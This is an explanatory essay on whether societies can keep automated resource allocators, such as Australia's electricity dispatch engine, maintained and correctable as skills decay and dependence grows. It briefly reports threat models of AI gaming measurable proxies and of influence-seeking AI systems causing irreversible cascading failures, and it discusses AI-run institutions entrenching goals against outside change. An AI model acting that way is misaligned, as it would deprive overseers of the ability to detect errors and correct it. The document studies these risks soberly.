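# Can a society keep automated systems that allocate critical resources maintained and correctable?

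## What the question asks

An automated allocator is a system that decides who or what receives a scarce resource, without a person approving each decision. Societies increasingly use such software, wholly or in part, to allocate electricity, donor organs, welfare payments, aircraft crews and credit. The question is whether a small group of people can keep the software running, notice when its results are wrong and change what it does, over decades in which its builders retire and its suppliers close. A society may lose that ability, or never build it, and find out only once it can no longer manage without the software. Wider public understanding matters less, since few people know how water mains work either, and that has seldom mattered.

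Every five minutes, the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) uses a program called the dispatch engine to choose which power stations will supply eastern Australia. The program accepts the cheapest offers first and moves up the price list until supply meets forecast demand, as the University of Queensland's *What is the National Electricity Market?* explains.

People have handed over the calculation and most of the decision. The Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC) writes the market's rules, and its *National Electricity Rules Chapter 3* (2021) requires AEMO to use the dispatch algorithm to set the output of each scheduled generating unit in each interval. According to AEMO's *Dispatch* (2022), a consultation draft of its operating procedure, AEMO then sends instructions electronically, where possible through an automatic control system that adjusts the unit's output. Control-room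 staff can add constraints and intervene, but the ordinary five-minute result does not need human approval.

People still set the goal, or nearly so. The rules define it as maximising the value of the electricity that buyers receive, as measured by their bids, minus the cost of supplying it, within limits that protect the network. AEMO's *Dispatch information* explains that each limit has a penalty factor, and these factors determine which limits the engine breaks when no solution meets them all. So part of the goal, the ranking of which limits to break first, is in a table of numbers. AEMO consulted market participants on the procedure, but someone who read only the general clause would not find the ranking. If engineers instead train a model to imitate past decisions, its goal is whatever pattern those decisions contained, and no clause states it.

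### Maintained and correctable

A system is *maintained* if someone keeps it doing its current job as parts wear out, inputs change and staff leave. It is *correctable* if the people answerable for it can tell when it is wrong and change it without more expense or disruption than they can bear. A system can have one of these properties without the other.

Suppose an engineer enters the wrong limit for a transmission line after an upgrade. The engine still solves on time and the lights stay on, but the wrong power stations are chosen to supply power. AEMO calls a failure to solve "unacceptable" and has arranged for the engine to return the next-best answer when limits conflict. That is sensible for a grid, but it means a bad input may not stop the engine. AEMO must at least report to participants any event in which it had to relax a limit. Now suppose officials at a welfare agency can rewrite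 the payment formula within a week, and do, while the agency's income records go stale and the money for new servers goes elsewhere. The agency can correct its system but is failing to maintain it.

The definition depends heavily on the words "at a cost they can bear". If fixing a wrong formula meant stopping all payments for six months, the agency would probably never use its right to fix it. Economists and historians of technology call the extreme case *lock-in*, in which changing course has become so burdensome that it no longer happens. A less extreme measure is the *time to correction*, which runs from the first sign of an error to a change that removes it. In Australian electricity dispatch, an error that takes one week to correct affects 2,016 allocations. Some of that damage is reversible, since AEMO's procedure provides for revising prices after a manifestly incorrect input, but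 the coal already burned cannot be recovered. When a donor organ is misallocated, nothing can be revised afterward.

### Repair, audit and redesign

Three kinds of work keep a system maintained and correctable. *Repair* restores a function. *Audit* checks whether the results are right. *Redesign* changes the goal or the structure. An organisation can be good at one and bad at another. For example, a team that restarts a failed server in minutes may not know whether the server's allocations are fair. All three need knowledge, legal authority, time, and a way to cope while the work is under way.

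Knowledge includes documents and code, but also *tacit knowledge*, which people learn by doing and written records do not capture. A *legacy system* is an old system still in use whose technology or builders are no longer readily available, and it is hard to work on because this tacit knowledge is missing. The Australian dispatch engine is not a legacy system, but knowledge of it is still unevenly spread. AEMO's *NEM Dispatch Engine (NEMDE)* describes a service that lets registered market participants edit an input file, run it through the production version of the engine and see the output. This is good for audits because a participant can change one number and see who gains. Users must pay an annual fee of 15,000 dollars plus tax, and they need the documents that set out the engine's formulation and detailed knowledge of the dispatch process, which AEMO does not offer to teach.

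Access to those documents depends on legal authority. According to the same page, the copyright owner, not AEMO, limits their distribution, so a third party decides who can read them even if AEMO is willing to share them. Authority also varies with the work. Under the 2021 rules, AEMO may investigate whether its algorithm is sufficient and, after consultation, publish recommendations, while AEMC decides on changes to the goal written in the rules.

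While engineers take a system apart, someone or something still has to do its job. A *fallback* is another way of doing that job, by hand or with a simpler system, that has been shown to work. Much of what organisations list as fallbacks does not meet that last condition. AEMO's procedure, for example, allows it to issue dispatch instructions "in some other form" if the normal processes are unavailable. That permission is useful, but it becomes a fallback only once staff have successfully issued instructions that way, in a real failure or a drill. Even then, it replaces only the channel for the instructions, and someone or something must still work out what to instruct.

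The time needed to maintain and correct these systems is easy to underestimate because repairs are often quick. A redesign may require running the old and new versions side by side for months, and it has to finish before the people who understand the old version leave.

### Dependence, and why timing matters

*Dependence* is the loss a society would suffer if the system stopped, given the alternatives then available. It differs from how much the system is used. A program that handles a few cases nobody else can handle can create more dependence than one that handles every case in the country but could quickly be replaced by clerks. Dependence can also grow while the software stays the same, because the alternatives decay as clerks retire and offices throw away the paper forms.

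Dependence on an automated system grows faster when the system works well. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes a study that modelled one bitterly cold week in Europe and found that AI control of heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10 percent. Grid planners have good reason to want benefits that large. But once they count the extra reserve as capacity and build less capacity elsewhere, switching the AI off causes a larger loss than it would have on the day they switched it on.

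A fallback is cheapest to build while the old way of working still exists. The people who know it are still employed, the equipment is still in the building, and the organisation can compare the two methods on the same cases every day. But the need is also least visible then, because the old method still works and preserving it looks like paying twice for one job. Ten years later the need is obvious, but the organisation has to reconstruct the skill from manuals. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper on AI in American infrastructure, makes this case for acting early, calling for safeguards before reversing course becomes prohibitively costly. It compares the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and points out that they have struggled with the resulting cyber threats ever since.

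This argument about costs has a weakness. Early on, nobody knows which systems will become indispensable, so some of the money will preserve methods that no one needs again. An old method can also become useless however carefully an organisation preserves it. RAND describes AI tools creating a grid that operates by the second, faster than human operators can respond. Even practised dispatchers would not be an adequate fallback on such a grid, so the fallback would have to be a simpler machine.

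### The operator, the organisation and the society

Claims that "we" are losing the ability to run our systems often fail to distinguish between people and organisations. *Deskilling* is the loss of a skill, in a person or an organisation, because a machine now does the work. An organisation can keep a skill that one of its people has lost. A dispatcher who has not balanced supply and demand by hand for ten years may no longer be able to, but her employer may still be able to if it keeps a small team in practice. A company whose engineers are all excellent can also be unable to fix its allocator, because its contract leaves the source code with the vendor.

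Besides skilled staff, an organisation needs someone who is responsible for acting on errors. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported from a 2024 workshop on AI in critical infrastructure (essential services such as power, water and transport) that it can be unclear who in a company is responsible for AI risk. One participant described this responsibility as a "hot potato" passed among senior executives.

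A society can have more capacity than any single organisation in it. Infrastructure companies lend each other staff in emergencies, and CSET recommends expanding such arrangements. Mutual aid fails, however, if all the companies have lost the same skill, or are waiting on the same supplier, at the same time. The performance of the whole system is also not simply the sum of each company's performance. In a working paper that RAND describes, researchers ran thousands of simulations of a power grid and found that overall performance began to slip as more of the companies operating the grid had AI. Companies with AI had more options and made unexpected moves, and those without it struggled to respond. The simulation is not a forecast, but it shows how each company could improve its own tools and leave the shared grid worse off.

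At this level, the question also covers foreign suppliers and AI systems. A country's allocators may work well even though no resident could rebuild them, which is tolerable while the supplier stays in business and on good terms with the country. A society might also use AI to maintain its software. That counts as retained capacity only if the people answerable for the allocator can still find errors and direct the changes, whoever or whatever writes the code. AI runs in data centres that need power, water and telecommunications, so AI and these services can depend on each other, as Pendleton and colleagues observe. An AI system that repairs the electricity dispatcher is a poor fallback in a blackout unless it has its own power supply.

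### AI in critical infrastructure in late 2026

An allocator need not use AI in the current sense of a model that learns from data. The Australian engine, for example, follows a written objective and written constraints. Learned models tend to be used alongside such engines. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, lists maintenance prioritisation and demand forecasting among the uses of AI at electric utilities. Ranking which equipment gets a crew first is a way of allocating crews, at least where nobody reviews the ranking, and a demand forecast determines how much generation a dispatcher calls on. Engineers could understand a dispatch engine perfectly and still not know why a learned model produced the forecast it received.

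CSET noted in 2024 that operators had used AI for prediction and anomaly detection for years, and CSIRO's *Topic 3 Control Room of the Future* records machine-learning prototypes for AEMO's control-room data in a project stage that ended in 2023. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, states in EPRI (2026) that AI is now moving rapidly from pilot projects to real-world deployment across the energy sector. The same announcement launches a project, with more than 25 founding members, to develop a common framework for judging whether an AI system is ready for use in a utility. AI is therefore being deployed before there is an agreed way to assess it. Several of the 278 research projects that the US Department of Energy announced in July 2026 concern grid operations, according to POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*.

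Nobody appears to have a full inventory of the critical infrastructure that already depends on AI. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure* reports "limited visibility" of where operators use AI and how dependent on it they are becoming. It adds that no widely adopted method exists for monitoring the effect on resilience. The project it describes, with the British government's AI Security Institute, aims to supply one. In the United States, New York has audited its utilities' use of AI and cited risk in a "growing dependency", according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

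The available counts are partial. Computer Weekly's *AI makes debut in Bridewell cyber security in CNI report* reports that 36 percent of organisations used AI to automate their response to security incidents, based on a survey of 600 cyber security professionals in British infrastructure organisations. The survey's sponsor, Bridewell, sells security services, and the figure concerns the defence of computer networks, not the allocation of power or water. It may be more informative that Bridewell's technology chief said the largest challenge with industrial control systems is knowing what equipment you have. If companies cannot list the devices on their networks, a national list of the models that influence those devices is unlikely to exist soon.

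To estimate dependence, an inventory would have to count the systems and also record what each one decides, whether a person approves the result, what the alternative is and when anyone last tried it. It would also need a record of failures, but CSET found no agreement on what counts as an AI incident or which incidents operators should report. Companies' own records may also be inadequate. One expert told Wilden that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". This is one person's judgement, but if it is roughly right, many utilities could not audit the AI systems they already have.

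### What could count as evidence

The question is about what happens over decades, and nobody has yet lived with the systems now going into service for that long. Arguments can identify how a society might lose or keep control, but they rarely establish how quickly that would happen. Mathematical models can give a speed if we accept their assumptions about learning and forgetting, which have to be tested separately. Experiments on people who stop practising a skill measure a real loss, usually over weeks or months and while colleagues and textbooks still preserve the old method.

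Archives and audits cover the longest periods, but they concern older machines. Tests of AI systems as maintainers concern the relevant machines, though results from one year's models may not hold for the next year's. Case reports show what people did when an allocator failed or went wrong. They over-represent disasters because smooth takeovers leave little record. Rules show what institutions require, and exercises show what staff can manage when they have had time to prepare.

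The same system could involve a slow loss of skill, a fast-changing technology and a rare failure, but each of these methods suits only one or two of them. A thirty-year experiment would detect the loss of skill, but the software it studied would be outdated by the time the results were published.

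## Arguments that control will be lost, and arguments that it can be kept

Most predictions that societies will lose control of their automated systems rest on four premises. Organisations that hand decisions to machines outcompete those that do not. People lose the ability to make those decisions when they stop making them. Going back becomes harder as more of society comes to depend on the machines. And errors become apparent only after much of that dependence has built up. If all four hold, a society will tend to discover a serious error in an automated allocator only when it has lost the skill to do the job another way and stopping the system would do too much harm.

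The parts of this argument come from a short story, a mathematician's lecture, a book about technology policy and several recent papers on AI, and no single author put them together in this form. Some parts are better supported than others.

### Competition rewards delegation

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out the competitive premise in full in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and resource allocation, so that a company that insisted on strict human oversight would lose business to one that did not. A person needs years to acquire expertise, whereas a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Employers also have to pay minimum wages and payroll taxes and meet safety standards for people, and in early 2025 Kulveit and colleagues saw few equivalent costs for software.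 States face similar pressure from rival states.

This describes banks and airlines better than it describes many public allocators. Nobody competes with AEMO to dispatch eastern Australia's power stations, and a welfare claimant cannot switch to another agency. Such bodies delegate for other reasons, such as a tight budget or a market that has to be recalculated every five minutes. A government can resist budget pressure more easily than a company can resist a rival, because it does not need others to hold back too.

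David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, thought competition posed a different danger because it could reduce the number of options (Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Once rivals all assume that one technology is the future, they compete to perfect it and stop exploring alternatives. That may matter more to a society than one company's weak oversight, since it leaves the society with nothing to switch to.

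### Unused capacity decays

E. M. Forster imagined the end of this process in *The Machine Stops* (1909). People in the story live in underground cells, where a worldwide Machine supplies their food, air, light and conversation. The engineers who understood the whole Machine are dead. They left full directions, but each successor has mastered only a portion. Year by year, people serve the Machine with "increased efficiency and decreased intelligence".

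When a character called Vashti hears gasping noises in her music, she complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus. She threatens to go to the Central Committee, but it accepts complaints only through the Mending Apparatus committee, which refuses to tell her whether anyone else has complained. The noises continue, and she comes to hear them as part of the melody. Other people get used to mouldy fruit and stinking bath water. Then the beds stop appearing, which nobody can get used to, and the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. A popular lecturer persuades his audience to wait patiently until it recovers.

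By the end of E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", people in Sumatra are told to learn about the central power station, even though it is in France. People scream for the respirators they would need to survive outside, but their society abolished respirators years earlier. Vashti's door is about the only fallback left, and it still opens because it works on a simple hinge with no connection to the power station.

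Forster's story is not evidence that people would behave like this, and he made his case easier by having a single Machine, with no rival supplier and no foreign engineers. But he saw that a society can have complete manuals and plenty of specialists and still have nobody who can trace a fault from one part of a system to another. He also saw that users who adapt to a fault stop reporting it.

*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes how a modern company might get into a similar position. AI produces work that looks like the work of skilled staff, so managers mistakenly conclude that they have replaced the skill. Rohde calls this mistake "capability masking". The company then hires fewer people and depends more on outside platforms. The remaining staff spend more time checking output, departing staff take undocumented knowledge with them, and fewer juniors learn the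 trade. Rohde calls this later loss of skill "capability erosion", and the company notices it when something unusual breaks.

Rohde's paper synthesises other people's work and does not measure how much capability any organisation has lost. Its best evidence for masking is a 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Experienced programmers working on their own large projects took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown may no longer hold. The misjudgement is more relevant here, because it suggests that even experts may not notice when a tool is harming their performance.

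Skills may also decline before any machine takes over the work. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". If students and employers expect AI to do a job soon, they have less reason to spend years learning or teaching it. A country could therefore run short of grid engineers while people still did most of the engineering. If the expected machine then arrived late or worked badly, the country would have lost the skill without having a working replacement.

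### Errors show late

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that criticism of a machine comes too late to be useful if understanding the machine takes longer than its task, even if people might eventually be able to understand any machine they built. He cited programs of the time that learned draughts by reviewing past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of training, could beat the people who had programmed them.

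An off switch does not solve this problem, because an operator who has the power to change a machine's course may lack the information to know that he should. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are. In another example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and is bankrupted by unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

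The bottle factory also shows that how late people notice an error depends on what they measure as well as on how fast the machine runs. During those six months, somebody could have counted the bottles in the warehouse in an afternoon. An electricity shortage may be obvious within seconds, but a welfare formula that slightly underpays one group can run for years without anyone outside that group noticing. So this premise is stronger for systems that keep running but allocate wrongly than for systems that stop.

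Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, explained in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) why better measurement may not be enough. Machine learning makes measurable goals easier to achieve, but much of what people care about is hard to measure. For example, a police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crime or by discouraging reports. When tools are weak, improving the number tends to serve its purpose too. More powerful tools can improve the number without serving the purpose, and an auditor who relies on the same number will see only progress. Christiano expected people in this scenario to grow richer for a while, and well-informed observers to disagree about whether things were going well.

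He also described a more sudden ending, in which some AI systems have learned to seek influence and a shock such as a war or a cyberattack sets off a cascade of failures that people cannot reverse. People who doubt this scenario because it requires AI systems with goals of their own still have reason to consider the gradual decline, which requires only bad measures and strong optimisation.

### Reversal grows more expensive

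Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, change has become "costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, repeats Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. Now everyone knows about the pollution, but whole cities depend on cars.

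Both halves of the dilemma depend on how widely a technology is deployed. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, explains that many effects of a technology become evident only when people deploy it widely and build it into social and economic life. Wide deployment also makes the technology hard to remove, because people adapt other technologies to it, and anyone who changes one must then change the others. A small pilot is easy to cancel, but it may be too small to reveal the harm.

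Genus and Stirling describe another mechanism, which Collingridge called the "hedging circle". Energy planners fear a shortage more than a surplus, so they assume high growth in demand and build more power stations of the kind they already have. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more, which seems to confirm the forecast. Each round makes the existing system look like the safe choice. Something similar could happen with an automated allocator if its managers always treated an interruption as the worst possible error and ignored the harm from years of slightly wrong decisions.

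Returning decisions from AI to people can bring large losses even if nothing has broken. *Gradual disempowerment*, published by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a hypothetical board that overrules its AI adviser and watches the share price fall because the AI had the better strategy. It also describes officials who find that they do not understand the AI systems behind key services well enough to change them successfully. The officials' dependence is more serious, because the board could still reverse course if it accepted the loss, while the officials would first have to relearn the system.

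### If one of the premises is false

The pessimistic conclusion depends on all four premises, though a society can suffer a good deal of harm if only some of them hold. If competition does not force organisations to delegate, an organisation that sees the danger can keep people in the job, and better policy can prevent the loss of control. If skills do not decay, people can take the work back whenever they need to, and the worst outcome is a period of expensive manual operation. If reversal stays easy, discovering errors late matters less, because the organisation can switch systems first and investigate afterwards. If errors show early, the organisation can correct them while the alternatives still exist.

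The conclusion also depends on how quickly skills fade compared with how quickly serious errors surface. If such errors surface within two years, losing a skill over thirty years poses little threat, but losing it in one year poses a large one. None of these authors measured either speed. The premises also leave out what people might do once they know about the problem, and Collingridge proposed many responses.

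### Collingridge's remedy

Collingridge thought that people could not predict a new technology's effects well enough to pick the best design, so he advised them to pick designs that make mistakes survivable. Croy reports that Collingridge called a decision easy to correct if people could find out quickly and cheaply that it was wrong, if the damage in the meantime was small, and if they could undo that damage quickly and cheaply. He treated making such decisions as equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control and to keeping future options open.

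According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge preferred many small units to a few large ones and was wary of projects with long lead times, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. His case studies included nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle. If nobody knew what a remedy would cost, he advised choosing the option with low fixed costs, so that a mistake would waste less money. He wanted people to keep monitoring technologies after they became entrenched, and to avoid decisions they could not take in small steps.

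Collingridge also distrusted letting a few experts dominate a field. In the 1930s, findings by Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the environment, led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Collingridge wanted rival interest groups to share power, each with a veto. But as Genus and Stirling point out, he did not explain how to decide who counts as affected by a technology or how weaker groups could make powerful ones listen. This gap is serious for automated allocators, because a patient waiting for a kidney has very little power over the body that ranks patients.

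His main criteria fit into a sum. If a mistake does harm *h* each week, goes undetected for *d* weeks, and then takes *r* weeks and a cost of *c* to fix by changing the system, its total cost is *h* × (*d* + *r*) + *c*. The time to correction, which starts at the first sign of an error, covers only *r*. An agency can therefore correct errors promptly and still do great harm if *d* is long.

Suppose a welfare formula underpays 1,000 households by 50 dollars each a week, so that *h* is 50,000 dollars. If the agency takes a year to notice the error and six months to fix it, the households lose 3.9 million dollars. If a monthly check of sample cases finds the error in four weeks and the agency fixes it in two more, they lose 300,000 dollars. The check and the faster repair together save the households 3.6 million dollars, but they save nothing if the error never happens.

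Croy objects that easy correction costs money, and that to decide how much to spend on it, a developer must estimate how often mistakes will happen and how bad they will be. This is the kind of prediction that Collingridge ruled out. Croy also thinks that "keep your options open" is poor advice as it stands, because every decision closes some options and opens others. People need more *desirable* options, and identifying those also takes some foresight. In an emergency, it may even be reasonable to accept a less flexible system that works sooner.

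I find the objection damaging to Collingridge's claim of near-total ignorance, but much less damaging to his advice.

Croy points out that prediction comes in degrees. In 1990 people could foresee far more about the electric car than anyone in 1908 could foresee about the petrol car. Allocators' errors are also partly predictable, since stale records and mistyped limits are familiar problems. An agency that cannot predict its next mistake can still make a reasonable guess at what a month of wrong payments would cost. Croy would not require every technology to be easy to correct, but he recommends that the alternatives under development always include some that are.

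### Work as a channel of correction

Collingridge assumed that somebody would want to correct the error, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that institutions will keep wanting to. They argue that economies and states have served people tolerably well both because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because institutions have needed people's work. States needed taxpayers, soldiers and educated workers, which gave rulers a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. If AI does the work and generates the tax revenue, that reason weakens, even if every citizen keeps the vote.

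The argument applies to a single office as well as to a state. A clerk who sees an absurd payment can hold it back, tell her supervisor or call a newspaper. When the agency replaces her with software, it saves her salary but loses a person who could object. Her job description may not have mentioned objecting, so the agency may not think to replace that function.

Kulveit and colleagues do not expect one institution to correct the failures of another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and distributes the money to people who have lost their jobs. Those people then depend for their income on a government that no longer relies on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that rising prosperity could hide this change, since people might grow richer in absolute terms while their influence over the economy shrank.

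Their closest historical comparison is with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. The comparison only partly supports the argument. Norway was a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and remains one. Retired people in many countries do no paid work and still receive pensions and health care, partly because they vote. These cases suggest that institutions can keep serving people whose work they do not need, at least if the rights and habits were in place beforehand. They do not show what would happen if almost nobody's work was needed.

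Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reply more generally in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the means to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Anyone who predicts permanent loss of control has to explain how each of these would fail. This is a fair demand. Kulveit and colleagues explain why institutions might stop wanting to restore human control, but they say less about why a determined government could not do it.

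Another reply, which 80,000 Hours lists among the objections, is that advanced AI will help people deal with these problems. It could certainly help with audits, but Kulveit and colleagues suspect that human review of AI decisions may come to depend on more AI. People would then need a way to tell whether the reviewing system was working. Forster's committee had the same difficulty with the Mending Apparatus.

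### The case that control can be kept

Societies have always relied on things that most of their members do not understand. Kulveit and colleagues give an example that supports their opponents' case. A customer can reliably buy coffee because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas each do part of the work, and no one needs to understand all of it. If a harvest fails, the price rises, and buyers and growers elsewhere respond without knowing why. Forster's observation that nobody understands the whole is therefore not alarming in itself.

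Specialists protect the public best when they can compare suppliers, inspect each other's work and move between employers. An automated allocator can lack these safeguards. A coffee roaster who receives bad beans can find another supplier, but a power station cannot reject a dispatch instruction and ask a competing operator for a better one. Inside a single program, a wrong number can pass from one stage to the next without anyone seeing it who has a reason to reject it.

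Markets are also better at preserving skills that customers use now than skills that are rarely needed. An employer will pay for an engineer who fixes this week's faults, but it has less reason to pay for a dispatcher whose manual skills it may need once in twenty years, particularly if other companies and the public would bear most of the losses from a failure. The market is unlikely to preserve those manual skills on its own, but a regulator can require them or a public body can pay for them.

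Optimists can also point out that adoption takes time. Pilots preceded AI's current spread through the energy sector and gave engineers years to find problems. But that time helps only if engineers use it, which is hard without an agreed definition of an AI incident. Cars spread over decades, and governments still learned about their pollution late.

The argument that control can be kept is strongest where allocation works like the coffee trade, with several suppliers, visible faults and customers who can leave. It is weaker where there is only one operator and its errors are hard to see.

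### Institutions that last and software that rots

Advanced AI might remove the problem of retiring experts. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work) would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals and build institutions that competently pursued them for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

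Their argument rests on computers' ability to copy digital information exactly and use spare copies to repair damage. A human institution drifts because its founders die and their successors interpret the rules differently. An institution run by AI could store the systems that understood its original goals, keep copies in many places and consult an original copy whenever a new case raised a doubt. It would also need enough power to keep outsiders from disrupting it. The authors describe what such technology would make possible and do not claim that anyone will build it.

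If AI can make institutions very stable, the worry about maintenance largely goes away. An AI engineer who knew every part of an electricity dispatcher would never retire or lose unused skills, and its owner could copy it as often as necessary. But the worry about correction gets worse. If the engineers who set the penalty factors for AEMO's dispatch engine had ranked two network limits in the wrong order, a perfectly stable institution would preserve their table, keeping the electricity supply running but repeating the mistake indefinitely. In ordinary institutions, people forget things and disagree, and new staff ask why things work as they do. This makes maintenance harder, but it gives people chances to notice errors. A very stable institution would need to create those chances deliberately, by giving someone outside it the right to amend its goals.

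The economist Robin Hanson gives a reason to doubt that such stability is achievable. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a future economy run by computer emulations of human brains, he argues that large adapted systems become rigid. As programmers adapt software to new tools and tasks, each change makes the next one harder, until it is cheaper to start again. He expects emulated minds to grow less flexible with experience too, until younger ones have to replace them. Lehman's laws, which describe how large programs change over time, give a similar reason for doubt.

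Hanson and *AGI and Lock-in* can both be partly right. A stored copy of a program does not decay, but the program has to change to remain useful as the world around it changes. They disagree about whether an AI maintainer could keep making those changes without the software becoming messier and more rigid. If software becomes rigid because human programmers forget how it works and take shortcuts, a tireless maintainer with a perfect memory might prevent this. If adaptation itself causes rigidity, the AI maintainer would face the same problem and grow rigid too.

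Rigidity has one advantage for a society that wants to correct its allocators. A system that its owner must replace every few decades gives people a regular chance to reconsider its goals. To use that chance, they need to know what the old system did, including what nobody wrote down, and they need another way to allocate the electricity or the organs while they build the new one.

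## Mathematical models of expertise under delegation

Two mathematical models from 2026 address how people lose a skill that a machine has taken over, and whether they could get it back. One covers skill that people gain by practice and lose by delegating. The other covers knowledge that a profession shares and that its members add to while solving their own problems. In both, a society can end up with almost no expertise without anyone deciding to give it up. Neither is specifically about allocators.

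### Capability and delegation

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, a preprint by three electrical engineers, track two quantities that run from 0 to 1. *H* is human capability, where 1 means full competence, and *D* is the share of tasks that people hand to AI. Capability changes over time like this:

dH/dt = a(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − bHD

The term before the minus sign represents learning. People learn only from the tasks they still do themselves, so it includes (1 − *D*). They learn faster the more they already know, but slow down as they approach full competence. The small number *ε*, usually 0.01, represents what schools and training could still teach people who had lost the skill entirely, and *a* sets the overall speed of learning. The last term represents forgetting, which increases with the share of work people delegate and the skill they still have, at a rate set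 by *b*.

Delegation has its own equation:

dD/dt = gD(1 − D)(K − H) + sD(1 − D)M

*K* is the capability of the AI, on the same scale as *H*. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and less when it is worse. They also copy each other, so each person's delegation rises with *M*, the average level of delegation in the population. The constants *g* and *s* set the strength of these two effects.

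If the machine is slightly better than its users, they hand over some work, practise less and fall further behind, which gives them a reason to hand over more. Likewise, people who stay ahead of the machine delegate less and so practise more, which keeps them ahead. The equations therefore have two stable states, one with full capability and no delegation, and the other with no capability and total delegation. A boundary separates them, and the side a society starts on determines where it ends up.

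This result depends on people adjusting how much they delegate. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, analyse a closely related model and find that if delegation is fixed, skill settles at a single level wherever the learner starts, and more delegation lowers that level. Two stable states appear only when learners delegate more because the AI is outperforming them. So an employer who fixes the share of work that staff do by hand gives them practice and also stops falling skill from leading to more delegation. Huang and Vishnoi also show that better AI enlarges the set of starting points that lead to low skill, and that the low state is above zero if people learn something by studying the AI's output.

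### Where the 0.85 threshold comes from

Park and colleagues report that capability collapses once *K* passes about 0.85. That figure comes from a simulation of 100 people over 200 time steps, with random variation, which they ran 50 times for each value of *K*. Average capability ended above 0.80 when *K* was below 0.80, but it ended at 0.594 when *K* was 0.85, 0.162 when it was 0.90 and 0.045 when it was 0.95. At the steepest point, raising *K* by 0.01 lowered capability by 0.12. In the equations alone, the independent state remains stable for every *K* below 1, but Park and colleagues explain that random fluctuations push people across the boundary at lower values.

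The simulated people all began with a capability of about 0.8, so an AI at 0.85 was already better than most of them. Park and colleagues varied the speeds of learning, forgetting and adoption, the social pressure, and the share of tasks that AI can do, and the threshold stayed between roughly 0.82 and 0.92. But they list no test of the threshold with a different starting capability. The starting point matters a great deal in a model with two stable states, and the threshold would probably be higher if people began at 0.95.

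To compare real AI systems with the threshold, Park and colleagues divided AI scores on four tests, including medical licensing and bar exams, by the scores of human experts. The ratio was 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. By this measure, the world crossed the threshold more than three years ago. However, Park and colleagues call these values upper bounds, and exam scores are a poor measure of whether a machine can run a power grid.

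If *K* reaches 1, the independent state stops being stable and everyone in the model ends up dependent. Chess is a counterexample, because people still study the game and get better at it even though engines have been stronger than the best players for about two decades. This is partly because tournaments ban engines. The delegation equation has no term for bans or for enjoyment of the work.

### How fast a skill fades and returns

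If people delegate everything, the learning term disappears and capability shrinks exponentially, as exp(−*bt*). Park and colleagues set *b* at 0.02 a week to match a study of doctors who performed colonoscopies with AI. After 12 weeks, capability falls to exp(−0.24), or 0.79, of its starting level, which matches the 21 percent loss the study found. They fitted *b* in the same way to a classroom experiment and to studies of airline pilots and people who use satellite navigation.

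People who delegated everything would lose half their skill in eight months at the colonoscopy rate, but in 29 years at the pilots' rate of 0.002 a month.

Now suppose people stop delegating altogether. The forgetting term disappears, and the time it takes capability to rise from *H*₁ to *H*₂ is

t = ln[(H₂ + ε)(1 − H₁) / ((H₁ + ε)(1 − H₂))] / (a(1 + ε))

With *ε* at 0.01, recovery from 0.05 to 0.5 takes about 2.75/*a*. Everything therefore depends on *a*.

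| Learning rate *a*, per year | Basis | Years to recover from 0.05 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | Low end of the range fitted to school test scores | 344 |
| 0.013 | Best fit to school test scores | 212 |
| 0.038 | High end of that range | 72 |
| 0.5 | Roughly the pace at which pupils learn mathematics | 5.5 |

Park and colleagues write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. They give no parameters for this claim, and the paper uses three different learning rates: 1.0 for fitting the short studies, 0.05 in the simulations and 0.013 in the analysis of school tests. At the simulation rate, the formula above gives a recovery time from zero to 0.5 of about 92 time units, which would be less than a century even if each unit were a year. The paper gives 77.8 in one place and about 2,000 in another.

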